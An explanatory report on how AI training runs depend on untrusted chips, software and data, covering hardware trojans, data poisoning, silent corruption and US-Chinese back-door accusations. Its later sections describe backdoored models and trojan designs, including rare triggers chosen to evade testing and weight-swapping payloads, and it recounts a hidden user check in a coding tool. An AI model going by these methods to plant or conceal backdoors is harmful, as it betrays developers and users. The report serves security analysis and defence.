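# Security risks of training AI models on untrusted hardware and software: back doors and data corruption

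## How a training run depends on chips and software that others made

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large body of example data. Developers of the largest models do this on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend. Few developers make their own chips, and most write only a fraction of the software that runs on them. A training run's stack is everything it relies on, from chip design to training data. A part of the stack is untrusted when the user cannot verify that whoever made or runs it is honest. An untrusted supplier may be honest, but the security problem is what a dishonest one could do and whether anyone would notice.

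*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, divides these systems into three layers. The application layer holds the models and their databases. The software layer holds frameworks such as PyTorch, in which developers write models, and libraries such as cuDNN, which connect the framework to the chip. The hardware layer holds processors, memory and network equipment. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, 2025) divides them into five parts and treats data and the run-time environment separately.

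A training run depends on several parties. Banerjee and colleagues count the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner (usually a cloud company), the software developers, and the owners of the data and the model. One firm can fill several of these roles. In its annual report of February 2026, NVIDIA describes a software platform, CUDA, that runs on all its GPUs, together with hundreds of libraries, so a developer who buys its chips also relies on it for much of the code that runs on them. NVIDIA in turn depends on other companies. It says its supply chain is mainly in Asia, and Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, singles out the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as especially important for AI chips.

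### One training step

A training run repeats a short cycle many times. Each cycle begins with a batch, a set of examples from the training data. A data loader, a program that normally runs on the server's CPU, reads the batch from storage drives, converts it to the right numerical form and sends it to the accelerators. Anyone who controls the drives or the loader controls which examples the model learns from, and in what order.

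Next the model makes a prediction. The training code specifies a sequence of operations, most of them multiplications of large tables of numbers. A compiler translates these operations into instructions specific to the accelerator. A driver, the program through which the operating system controls a device, sends the instructions to the accelerator, which carries them out and keeps the intermediate results, known as activations, in its memory. The training code then compares the prediction with the correct answer and computes the loss, a number that measures the error.

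Working backwards from the loss, each accelerator computes a gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. In the simplest arrangement each of N accelerators holds a full copy of the weights and handles its own share of the batch. The accelerators exchange their gradients over the network, a communication library averages them, and every copy of the weights changes by the same rule:

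w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (1/N) × [g₁(t) + g₂(t) + … + g_N(t)]

Here w(t) is a weight at step t, η is the learning rate (a small number the developer chooses), and gᵢ(t) is the gradient from accelerator i. Most large runs use a refinement that rescales the gradient before subtracting it, and they split a model across several accelerators when it is too big for one. Neither changes what the calculation depends on. Every step also depends on firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls it. The drives, the network cards, the accelerators and the controller that manages the server all have firmware.

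One bad component can affect the whole run. Suppose four accelerators compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for a weight of 0.500, with a learning rate of 0.01. The average is 0.3, and the weight becomes 0.497. If the last accelerator returns 4.3 instead of 0.3, the average rises to 1.3 and the weight becomes 0.487 on all four machines. In general, averaging divides an error e in one gradient by the number of accelerators N, but every machine then applies the result, so each copy of the weight shifts by η × e / N, where η is the learning rate.

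Averaging gradients across accelerators also makes some errors harder to detect. If an accelerator makes a mistake after the averaging, while updating its own copy of the weights, comparing the copies reveals the error because that copy differs from the others. A mistake before the averaging affects every copy in the same way, so they still match. The loss may not reveal the error either. *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of hardware faults in language model training, describes how the system treats a corrupted value as valid, and how that value can then spread through activations and gradients into the weights without an obvious anomaly in the loss.

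### Who could change a chip, and when

The accelerator has its own long supply chain. *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, an Intel white paper (Areno, 2020), divides a chip's life into seven stages, from concept to deployment, and lists the known attacks on each. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), adds an eighth stage for the end of a chip's life, when discarded parts can end up in new equipment.

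Much of the concern comes from two handovers. In the first, chip companies license ready-made circuit blocks from vendors around the world and build them into their own designs. This is why *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious circuits, lists block vendors among the possible attackers, alongside rogue employees and foundries. The second handover happens because most chip companies own no advanced factory. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), they send an outside foundry a layout file that specifies the shape of the transistors and the wiring between them. The foundry, one of its process engineers, or somebody who intercepts the file could add or replace logic cells.

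The table sets out what each party could alter, following Areno's list for the most part.

| Stage | Who does the work | What they could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip company's engineers | The circuit itself, including functions that only a rare input activates |
| Licensed blocks | Outside vendors | Hidden functions in a block that otherwise meets its specification |
| Design tools | Software companies and makers of plug-ins | The circuit that the tool generates; the tool could also leak design files |
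| Fabrication | The foundry | Logic cells in the layout, or the masks that print it |
| Packaging and testing | The foundry or a contractor | Test results; genuine parts, exchanged for look-alikes |
| Provisioning | The manufacturer or a contractor | Cryptographic keys, and the electrical fuses that close off internal functions |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers | Wiring on the board; added or substituted components |
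| Delivery | Carriers and distributors | Parts and firmware, after the last factory test |
| Updates | The vendor, or an intruder in its update system | Firmware and drivers on machines already in service |

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made of a trigger (the condition that activates it) and a payload (what it then does). Rekhi and colleagues conclude that a trojan can enter a chip only before packaging: during design, the integration of licensed blocks, or manufacturing. Someone who handles the finished product can still tamper with the board or the firmware, but can't change the chip's circuit.

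Rekhi and colleagues also rank the attackers, on a scale where 10 means the designer, integrator and manufacturer all work together. The threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer knows the circuit's internals and can pick a trigger that hardly ever occurs by chance, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. Rekhi and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is a relative judgement, not based on measurement, but the reasoning seems sound.

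If the ranking is right, the risks of using a chip depend on who buys it. A Chinese developer who buys an American accelerator has to trust a foreign designer, the party with the most scope to hide something in the chip. An American developer buys the same chip from a domestic designer, so the main concern is the foundry and assembly plants abroad. This comparison considers only the ability to tamper with a chip, not the incentive. A company that sells chips worldwide has much to lose if someone finds a trojan in one of them, arguably more than a single engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

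Rekhi and colleagues call testing a critical stage, because a dishonest tester could let altered chips into the market. Even an honest tester cannot, in most cases, try every possible input, as Areno notes. A simple circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 580 years. An accelerator contains thousands of arithmetic units, as well as memory whose contents can affect what the circuit does next.

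### Back doors, flaws and faults

A back door is a deliberately hidden function that gives its author access or control, or that changes a system's behaviour in response to a chosen signal. Both equipment and models can contain one. For instance, a programmer might write a secret password into a server's firmware. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case in which researchers altered the training images of a road-sign classifier. The model recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but classified those with a yellow square stuck on them as speed-limit signs.

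A vulnerability can give an attacker the same access as a back door, but nobody intended it. For example, a programmer may forget to check the length of an incoming message, which lets an overlong message overwrite memory that it should never reach. The two can be very hard to tell apart, because a careful author could disguise a back door as this sort of mistake, and inspecting the code or circuit seldom shows whether a flaw was deliberate.

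A kill switch lets someone disable equipment remotely. For example, a manufacturer could send a command that stops a whole cluster of accelerators. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that China's internet regulator accused the company of building such switches into its chips. NVIDIA's denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejects the comparison with a smartphone's remote-wipe function because that is an optional software feature that the phone's owner controls. The distinction is fair, since it matters who controls the switch. A government could require a kill switch by law and publish the fact. The switch would then not be a back door, because it would not be secret, though a foreign customer might object to it just as much.

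Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns, and it requires no access to the developer's machines. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes one method. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages with his own content, which the next developer to download the dataset collects.

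Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error, is usually accidental. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, lists hidden defects in the silicon, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage settings among the causes, and contrasts such errors with crashes, which at least halt the run. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service because of such errors. Most of the disturbances were small, but some models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy machines. If an attacker could make a chip err in the same way, the errors would look like those of a worn-out part.

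### What an attacker could want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they compromise privacy, availability or integrity. For generative models, they add a fourth category for attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on use. In a training run, privacy attacks steal data or weights, availability attacks stop or degrade the work, and integrity attacks change how the finished model behaves.

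To steal data, malicious software has to get onto a machine and then send the data out. In late 2022, someone uploaded a package to the main public index of Python software under the name "torchtriton", which was also the name of a genuine component of PyTorch's test releases. Smith and Ingram recount that the installation program preferred the public index by default, so users received the fake package, which collected user names, system settings and files and sent them to the attacker. On a cluster with no outside connection, the package could not have sent the attacker anything.

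Degrading a training run is harder to detect than stopping it, which the victim notices at once. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or vendor of circuit blocks that alters the circuit so that its arithmetic units wear out early. The chip passes the factory's tests but starts making errors later, when the customer is using it.

Changing a model's behaviour in a chosen way is the hardest of these aims for an attacker working through the hardware. A chip processes numbers, and the attacker can't tell from a single number which part of the model's behaviour it helps produce. Random errors may make a model worse, but to make it misread one particular sign, the attacker has to know which weights to change and in what direction. Someone who supplies data or training code has a much easier task, because they can provide examples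 of the desired behaviour and the training process will adjust the weights to fit them.

### During training or afterwards

The same chip can cause both kinds of compromise. An accelerator that corrupts gradients during training alters the weights, and the damage remains when the weights are copied to other machines, even fault-free ones. Vassilev and colleagues would count this as model poisoning, their term for attacks that modify the model or the training process itself. If an accelerator corrupts results only while somebody uses the finished model, the weights are unchanged, and moving the model to a clean machine solves the problem.

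*HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack aimed at small specialised chips, in which the attacker puts part of the mechanism into the model and the rest into the hardware. Someone who examines only the weights misses the hardware part, and a copy of the weights on another chip lacks it.

An operator who finds a bad accelerator in a machine that only runs a model can replace the part and carry on. If training was compromised, the developer has to go back to a copy of the weights saved before the compromise began, if anyone can establish when that was, or train again from the start. Further training on clean equipment may not be enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which back doors in a ready-made model survived both additional safety training and fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular task. Many companies build their products on models that somebody else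 trained, so a compromise can affect people who never bought or heard of the hardware where it began.

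## What officials say, and on what grounds

In 2025 and 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing repeatedly warned that the other country's chips and software might contain back doors. In their main statements, no officials claimed that a foreign chip could corrupt what an AI model learns. People who make that claim infer it from broader warnings about espionage and sabotage, and the evidence behind those warnings varies a good deal.

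### Huawei's chips and the AI Action Plan

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend accelerators to enforce export controls. It argued that Huawei had probably developed or made the chips with American technology in breach of US rules, and that a company which knowingly used them could therefore break the law too. In its first announcement the department went further, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls. It soon replaced that sentence with a vaguer warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models. Neither version alleged a back door, and a buyer would face the legal risk even if Huawei had never tampered with the chips.

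In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House raised the risk of back doors in models, but not in chips. It told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries for security vulnerabilities, including possible back doors. It also wanted the domestic computing stack to consist of American products and adversaries' technology to be kept out of the power and telecoms networks that support AI development. The plan is mainly evidence of official concern, because it gives no example of a compromised chip or model, which is normal for a document that sets tasks for government agencies.

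### The senators' letter on DeepSeek

Just over a week later, on 1 August, seven Republican senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model anyone can download. They asked him to identify and evaluate any potential back doors or vulnerabilities in Chinese open models (Senator Young's office, 2025).

The senators cited a press report that US officials believed DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with Beijing. They noted that the security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories and secret keys. They also noted that a Wall Street Journal reporter had got R1 to write a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenage girls. As a precedent, they cited Congress's decision to pay for removing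 Huawei's telecoms equipment from American networks.

These are reasons to be careful with DeepSeek, but none of them is evidence of a back door. The open database was a vulnerability that exposed DeepSeek's own secrets. A model that writes harmful text on request may simply have had too little safety training. The senators' detailed questions are largely about user data reaching China, which depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's own app sends conversations to the company's servers, but an American firm that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines need not send anything to China. A back door in the weights would come with the download, but none of the four numbered questions is specifically about one.

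### A ban on certain Chinese chips in government purchases

The FAR Council, which represents the main purchasing agencies and writes the US government's purchasing rules, makes the fullest American case against foreign chips. Starting on 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain certain semiconductors. In February 2026 the council proposed a rule to implement most of this ban (FAR Council 2026).

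The statute names three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei and others, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Secretary of Commerce or of Defense can add any company owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the government of a "foreign country of concern". Huawei is not one of the three, but the ban would cover any of its Ascend accelerators that SMIC manufactured.

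The FAR Council argues that adversaries have many opportunities to insert hardware back doors, malicious firmware and malicious software into a chip during production. Once the chip is inside a finished product, it adds, the difficulty of finding and dealing with the problem "grows exponentially". This fits how Areno and Rekhi and colleagues describe the supply chain, although the Council offers no measurement to justify "exponentially". As evidence, it cites government reviews of the supply chain and eight ransomware attacks on the semiconductor industry in 2022. Ransomware can halt a chip factory, but such attacks are little evidence that anybody has altered a chip, and the Council cites no chip in which anybody has found a back door.

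The proposed rule doesn't require anyone to test a chip either. A company that wants to sell to the government must make a "reasonable inquiry" into who made the semiconductors in its products, for instance by searching manufacturers' websites and asking its suppliers, and then certify the result. If it later discovers a banned chip, it has 72 hours to report it, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Because the rule excludes chips by origin, it would block a harmless chip from SMIC but allow an altered one from an approved factory. That's crude, but reasonable if the Council is right that tampering is very hard to find afterwards.

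The Council estimates that the rule would cost $1.86 billion over ten years before discounting, including $530 million in the first year, and expects companies and other members of the public to bear almost all of it. Even very small purchases fall under the rule. To limit the disruption, the Council would exempt commercial products until 23 December 2028 if they have no alternative source, and agency heads could waive the ban for up to two years at a time. Agencies may also keep equipment bought before the ban and continue buying spare parts for it. A back door in an old machine would be just as dangerous as one in a new machine, so this exemption presumably reflects the cost of replacing everything.

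The public had until 20 April 2026 to comment on the proposal. Congress set the ban's starting date in the statute, so a delay in finishing the rule would not by itself postpone the ban. Private AI developers could still buy the chips for their own use. But a government contractor or subcontractor that designs chips with American technology and buys from the banned manufacturers would have to tell its non-government customers when a product contains covered chips.

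### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

Chinese officials make much the same case about American products. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned on its WeChat account that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain back doors built in by their makers. A manufacturer could then send a particular signal to switch on a microphone, for example, or to make a device collect data and send it back. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article with translations of the official texts, also reports that the ministry suggested Chinese chips and operating systems for people in the most sensitive posts, and advised organisations to check device logs and watch for abnormal network traffic.

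Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator designed to fit within American export limits. The regulator claimed that serious security problems had been found in NVIDIA's chips, and ordered the company to explain the risks of back doors and vulnerabilities in the H20 and submit supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

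Neither ground is evidence about the H20. The lawmakers wanted to add a feature to exported chips, which suggests they didn't think the chips already had it. A company can also know how to build a shutdown function without putting one in its products.

NVIDIA answered the same evening that its chips contained no back doors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware back door in the company's chips could allow functions such as remote shutdown. In principle, firmware could stop a chip from starting after it received a certain message, or an extra circuit could cut the power. Showing that the H20 has such a function would require identifying the circuit or code, or demonstrating the shutdown on a real chip. The regulator does not appear to have published any such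 finding.

Even so, the accusation could hurt NVIDIA. Under Chinese law a summons is not usually a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would be much more serious. China opened one into the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled against the company less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

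### The hidden check in Claude Code

A Chinese warning of July 2026 had firmer evidence. It concerned Claude Code, a programming assistant from the American company Anthropic, which doesn't offer its models in China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026) reports that a Reddit user discovered a concealed check in the program, present since version 2.1.91 of 2 April.

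The check ran when someone connected through a proxy, a server that relays traffic and can disguise where it comes from. Claude Code compared the computer's time zone with two Chinese ones and searched the proxy's address for Chinese domains and AI companies. It then encoded the result in the prompt, the text that goes to the model, by changing the date format and swapping an apostrophe for one that looks almost the same. Anthropic could read the result, but a user would not see the difference. According to the Reddit user, Anthropic had also scrambled the code so a simple text search would miss it and left the check out of the release notes.

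Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, described the check as an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and "distillation" (training one model on the output of another). He said the team had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove it for a while, and would do so in the next release.

On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned about versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and advised users to uninstall them or upgrade. *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, an English account of the notice in the state newspaper Global Times, describes a monitoring mechanism that could send a user's region and "identity identifiers" to a remote server without consent. The technology company Alibaba had already told its employees to stop using the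 program from 10 July, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*, reports Anthropic's reply that users in China were not supposed to have the product. This is a fair point about who may use Claude Code, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company collected information in secret.

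The ministry's term "back door" seems accurate in a narrow sense, because Anthropic deliberately hid the function and the program behaved differently when it detected a chosen signal. According to the published analysis, however, the function disclosed only a few facts about the user's time zone and proxy, and gave Anthropic no new control over the computer. The Reddit user worried more that Claude Code can already read files and run commands, so Anthropic could do far more with another hidden function. This matters to anyone who uses such a tool to write training code.

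The case is useful evidence because the company, which had a reputation to lose, admitted hiding a function from its customers. Someone outside the company found the function within about three months by examining a program on an ordinary computer, which is easier than inspecting the circuits of an accelerator.

### The Chip Security Act and location checks

The tracking proposal that alarmed the Chinese regulator is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. American rules bar exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. The bill would require chipmakers to track exported chips and tell the government if they suspect any have gone to prohibited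 users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

A chip need not contain a satellite receiver for this. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server as one option. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

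d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the server, t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China. Indirect cables and processing time add to the delay, so the real distance is usually much shorter than the limit.

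The owner can slow down a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. The weak point is the key, because a smuggler who managed to extract it could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A slow or missing reply is also hard to interpret, since the chip may be in China, behind a congested network, or switched off.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours the bill, writes that developers have demonstrated the delay method on NVIDIA's H100. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions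 that of course they could track the chips, though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this, but its later conduct makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for the simpler forms of tracking.

A location check only requires the chip to respond to a query, and the chip keeps calculating whatever the response is, whereas a kill switch makes it stop. But a small addition could turn a location check into a kill switch. If the firmware shut the chip down after 30 days without a successful check, whoever ran the landmark server could disable the chip by refusing to reply.

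This is one reason why critics call the checks a back door. Another is that attackers can target any function that accepts messages from outside, and a mistake in its code could let them in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes this objection in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, arguing that location checks could compromise the systems that depend on American chips, including those of allied countries. The Chinese regulator fears what the American government and NVIDIA could do with the function, rather than what an outside hacker could.

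A location check under a published law isn't strictly a back door, and neither is a kill switch that a government openly requires. But a foreign owner who can't read the firmware has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the check only answers the server. So the Chinese objection has some merit, even though the evidence against the H20 is weak.

The bill might not lead to location checks by signal. In the 2025 draft, the alternatives include periodic inspections at the customer's site and certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips, neither of which adds anything to the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law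 to impose a requirement, and could choose the method. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrived. If the Department shared that concern, it would have a reason to prefer a signal from the chip.

In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that reports the condition and location of its accelerators. It estimates location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the customer installs the program and can inspect its source code, and that NVIDIA says the program can't disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs doubted that the software would do much against smuggling because customers could decline to take part.

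NVIDIA has since made the system harder to decline. It first reportedly required Southeast Asian cloud companies to join as a condition of official partner status. It then announced that all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States would have to use it, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress in late 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that NVIDIA will inspect some sites in person, though the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing. The software would let NVIDIA verify the identity and location of chips when Commerce Department officials carry out inspections.

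This arrangement is clearer for a foreign customer than a hidden function in the chip, because the customer knows the program is there and can monitor the data it sends. But the announcement also weakens NVIDIA's 2025 answer to the Chinese accusation, which stressed that nobody else had access to a customer's chips. The company now does business with some foreign customers only if they report where their chips are, partly for the benefit of American officials. This falls far short of remote control, but Chinese officials could cite it as evidence that an American supplier serves its government's interests.

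The Chip Security Act has moved forward as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), the Act's Republican sponsor in the House, offered an amendment that would start with a government study of possible tracking methods and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. By mid-July the Senate's defence bill was likely to include the Act too, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office. In early December Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to attach the Act to the final package with minimal changes. They had not yet released the text, and both houses still had to vote.

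### The argument behind the warnings

American and Chinese officials rely on the same argument, though they rarely set it out in full. It has four premises: a state can compel a supplier to help it, the supplier has access to its customers' systems, the customers would struggle to find any tampering, and the state has a motive to order it. If all four are true, a cautious buyer should avoid suppliers from a rival country even without evidence against a particular product.

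The claim about compulsion is the easiest to support. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. American law also lets the government demand secret cooperation from certain companies, and the Chip Security Act would openly oblige chipmakers to help track their products. But a government may never use such powers, and a company may not be able to carry out an order in secret. Putting a trojan in an accelerator's circuit would probably take several engineers, any of whom might talk. An American company could also challenge the order in court. Companies sometimes act without being compelled, too. Anthropic says it put its check in Claude Code to protect its own business.

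Suppliers certainly have some access, but how much they could do with it depends on the product and on how the customer uses it. NVIDIA provides the drivers and libraries as well as the chip, so it has many places to hide something. But to switch off a cluster on command, it would need to get a signal to the machines, which is much harder if the operator disconnects them from the internet. Disconnecting them also makes data theft harder. It protects less against corrupted training, because a trojan could start producing errors after a set number of calculations, without any outside signal.

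Officials argue that foreign chips may corrupt AI models because the chips may have back doors. This argument supports a fear of sabotage better than a fear of control. A chip's designer could spoil a training run, but planting a chosen behaviour through the hardware is much harder, partly because the designer finishes the chip long before the customer decides what to train. The argument gives more support to a fear of control when it is applied to a ready-made model such as R1, because the supplier chose the data and the training code.

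The claim that tampering is hard to find is plausible for chips, given the number of possible inputs and the many parties involved. But it also makes accusations hard to assess. If nobody finds a back door, the accuser can say that it must be well hidden, and NVIDIA has no obvious way to prove that the H20 doesn't have one. Domestic suppliers would have the same problem, since an American foundry can employ a dishonest engineer and a Chinese designer can license a circuit block from a vendor it knows little about. If tampering is that hard to find, that is a reason to develop better ways to check all equipment, because a ban on certain countries' products removes only some of the possible sources of tampering.

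The US and Chinese governments have an obvious interest in each other's AI projects, which gives both a motive to plant back doors. Officials tend to leave out what a government would lose if one were discovered. If researchers found a trojan in an NVIDIA accelerator, the US would lose sales as well as influence over much of the world's AI infrastructure. A Chinese supplier that hopes to sell abroad runs a similar risk. Intelligence agencies can often get what they want more easily by stealing a password or exploiting an accidental vulnerability. A hidden function in a chip makes most sense for a rare and very important target, or in a war, when lost sales would matter less.

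Accusers can have commercial motives. The Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA just after Washington had decided to allow H20 sales again, while Huawei was competing for the same customers. According to Geopolitechs, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that the H20 was not advanced and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China, and these remarks made Chinese commentators more suspicious of the chip. In their letter, the seven senators raised security concerns about DeepSeek but also complained about China's strategy for winning the AI competition. Both the Action Plan and the Chinese security ministry recommended domestic products, which suits each country's chip industry.

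These motives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the accusations are false, because a government that wants to help its own chipmakers would also publicise a real back door in a rival's product.

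## Hidden circuits in AI chips

The case against foreign accelerators depends on a supplier being able to hide a working trojan in one. Researchers have designed such trojans since at least 2018, and many are small and hard to detect. But the best-known ones attack image classifiers after training. There is much less evidence that a chip could plant a chosen behaviour in a large model during training.

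### Trigger and payload

A trojan must stay inactive through the factory's tests and the buyer's, so its author needs a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never satisfy. The simplest kind compares a value inside the chip with a stored one. If the circuit compares 40 bits, a random value matches about once in 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts. A tester who fed in a billion random values a second would probably find the match within an hour. But if the trigger requires a second specific 40-bit value immediately after the first, the same test would take about 38 million years on average.

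A trigger can also be a counter. A 50-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes 13 days to fill, probably longer than anyone would spend testing a single chip. In *HAMLOCK*, the attack that splits a back door between model and chip, the chip's trigger could be two visual patterns at once, several patterns in a fixed order, or a certain number of uses. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that malfunctions only after a certain mileage, when the failure would look like wear.

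Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe two ways for a payload to change a value. A multiplexer, which switches between two inputs, can replace the correct result with a false one, or a modified multiplier can return a wrong answer for a few rare inputs. A payload that leaks data might copy a secret key to memory that the attacker can read. One that stops the chip might block the clock signal that drives its circuits. The attacker needs to know far more to design some payloads than others.

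| Payload | Who could most easily insert it | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the chip | Designer, vendor of a licensed block, or foundry | Where a clock, reset or power line runs |
| Degrades the results | Designer, vendor of a licensed block, or foundry | Where the arithmetic units are |
| Leaks data | Designer, or vendor of a block that handles memory or network traffic | Where the data passes, and a route out of the building |
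| Changes a chosen behaviour of a model | Designer or block vendor, usually with further access after the sale | The model's weights, and where the software puts them in memory |

A foundry that wants to tamper with a circuit must first work out what each part does, because the design comes without an explanation. Some designers make this harder with logic locking, which adds gates to the circuit so that it calculates correctly only with a secret key. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes how a dishonest foundry could exploit this defence by finding a wrong key that makes the accelerator misclassify one type of input while it handles the others almost normally. The attack adds no circuit for an inspector to find, but somebody still has to get the wrong key into the chip.

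### Altering a finished model

Clements and Lao were among the first to try attacking a neural network with a hardware trojan. They imagined a chip with a trained model wired into it, and an attacker in the supply chain who could read all the weights but had none of the training data. They suggested that a drug seller might want a diagnostic device to misdiagnose selected patients, or that a government might press a foundry or designer to alter products meant for export.

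The attacker picks an image and calculates the values it would produce at some layer of the network. The trigger activates when the layer receives values close to these, and the payload then changes the output of a few neurons just enough to produce a wrong answer. Clements and Lao tested this attack on two seven-layer networks, one with about 80,000 neurons for handwritten digits and one with about 100,000 for small colour photographs. The attack worked at least 95% of the time in every setting, and the networks' answers to ordinary test images did not change.

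In the paper's detailed results, the attack needed to alter only 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of the digit network, fewer than two out of 5,880, to make the network give a wrong answer. Making it give a digit of the attacker's choice took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The abstract gives 0.03%, the paper's best-known figure, as enough for a chosen answer too. Clements and Lao simulated everything in software and did not measure how much circuitry the trojan would take. Their trojan also recognises only a single image, so the attacker has to present that image or a very close copy.

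Most accelerators load their weights from memory, and the same chip may run many different models. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) presents a trojan designed for such chips. The attacker adds an empty trojan to the accelerator before manufacture. Once the chip is in use, the attacker copies the model from a device, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the trojan. The trojan then checks the memory address of each block of weights entering the chip and replaces the chosen weights. The model in memory stays the same, so inspecting it there doesn't reveal the attack.

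The trojan has little room for new values, so the attacker wants to change as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem:

minimise the number of non-zero entries in δ, such that f(x, w + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T, w + δ) = "right of way"

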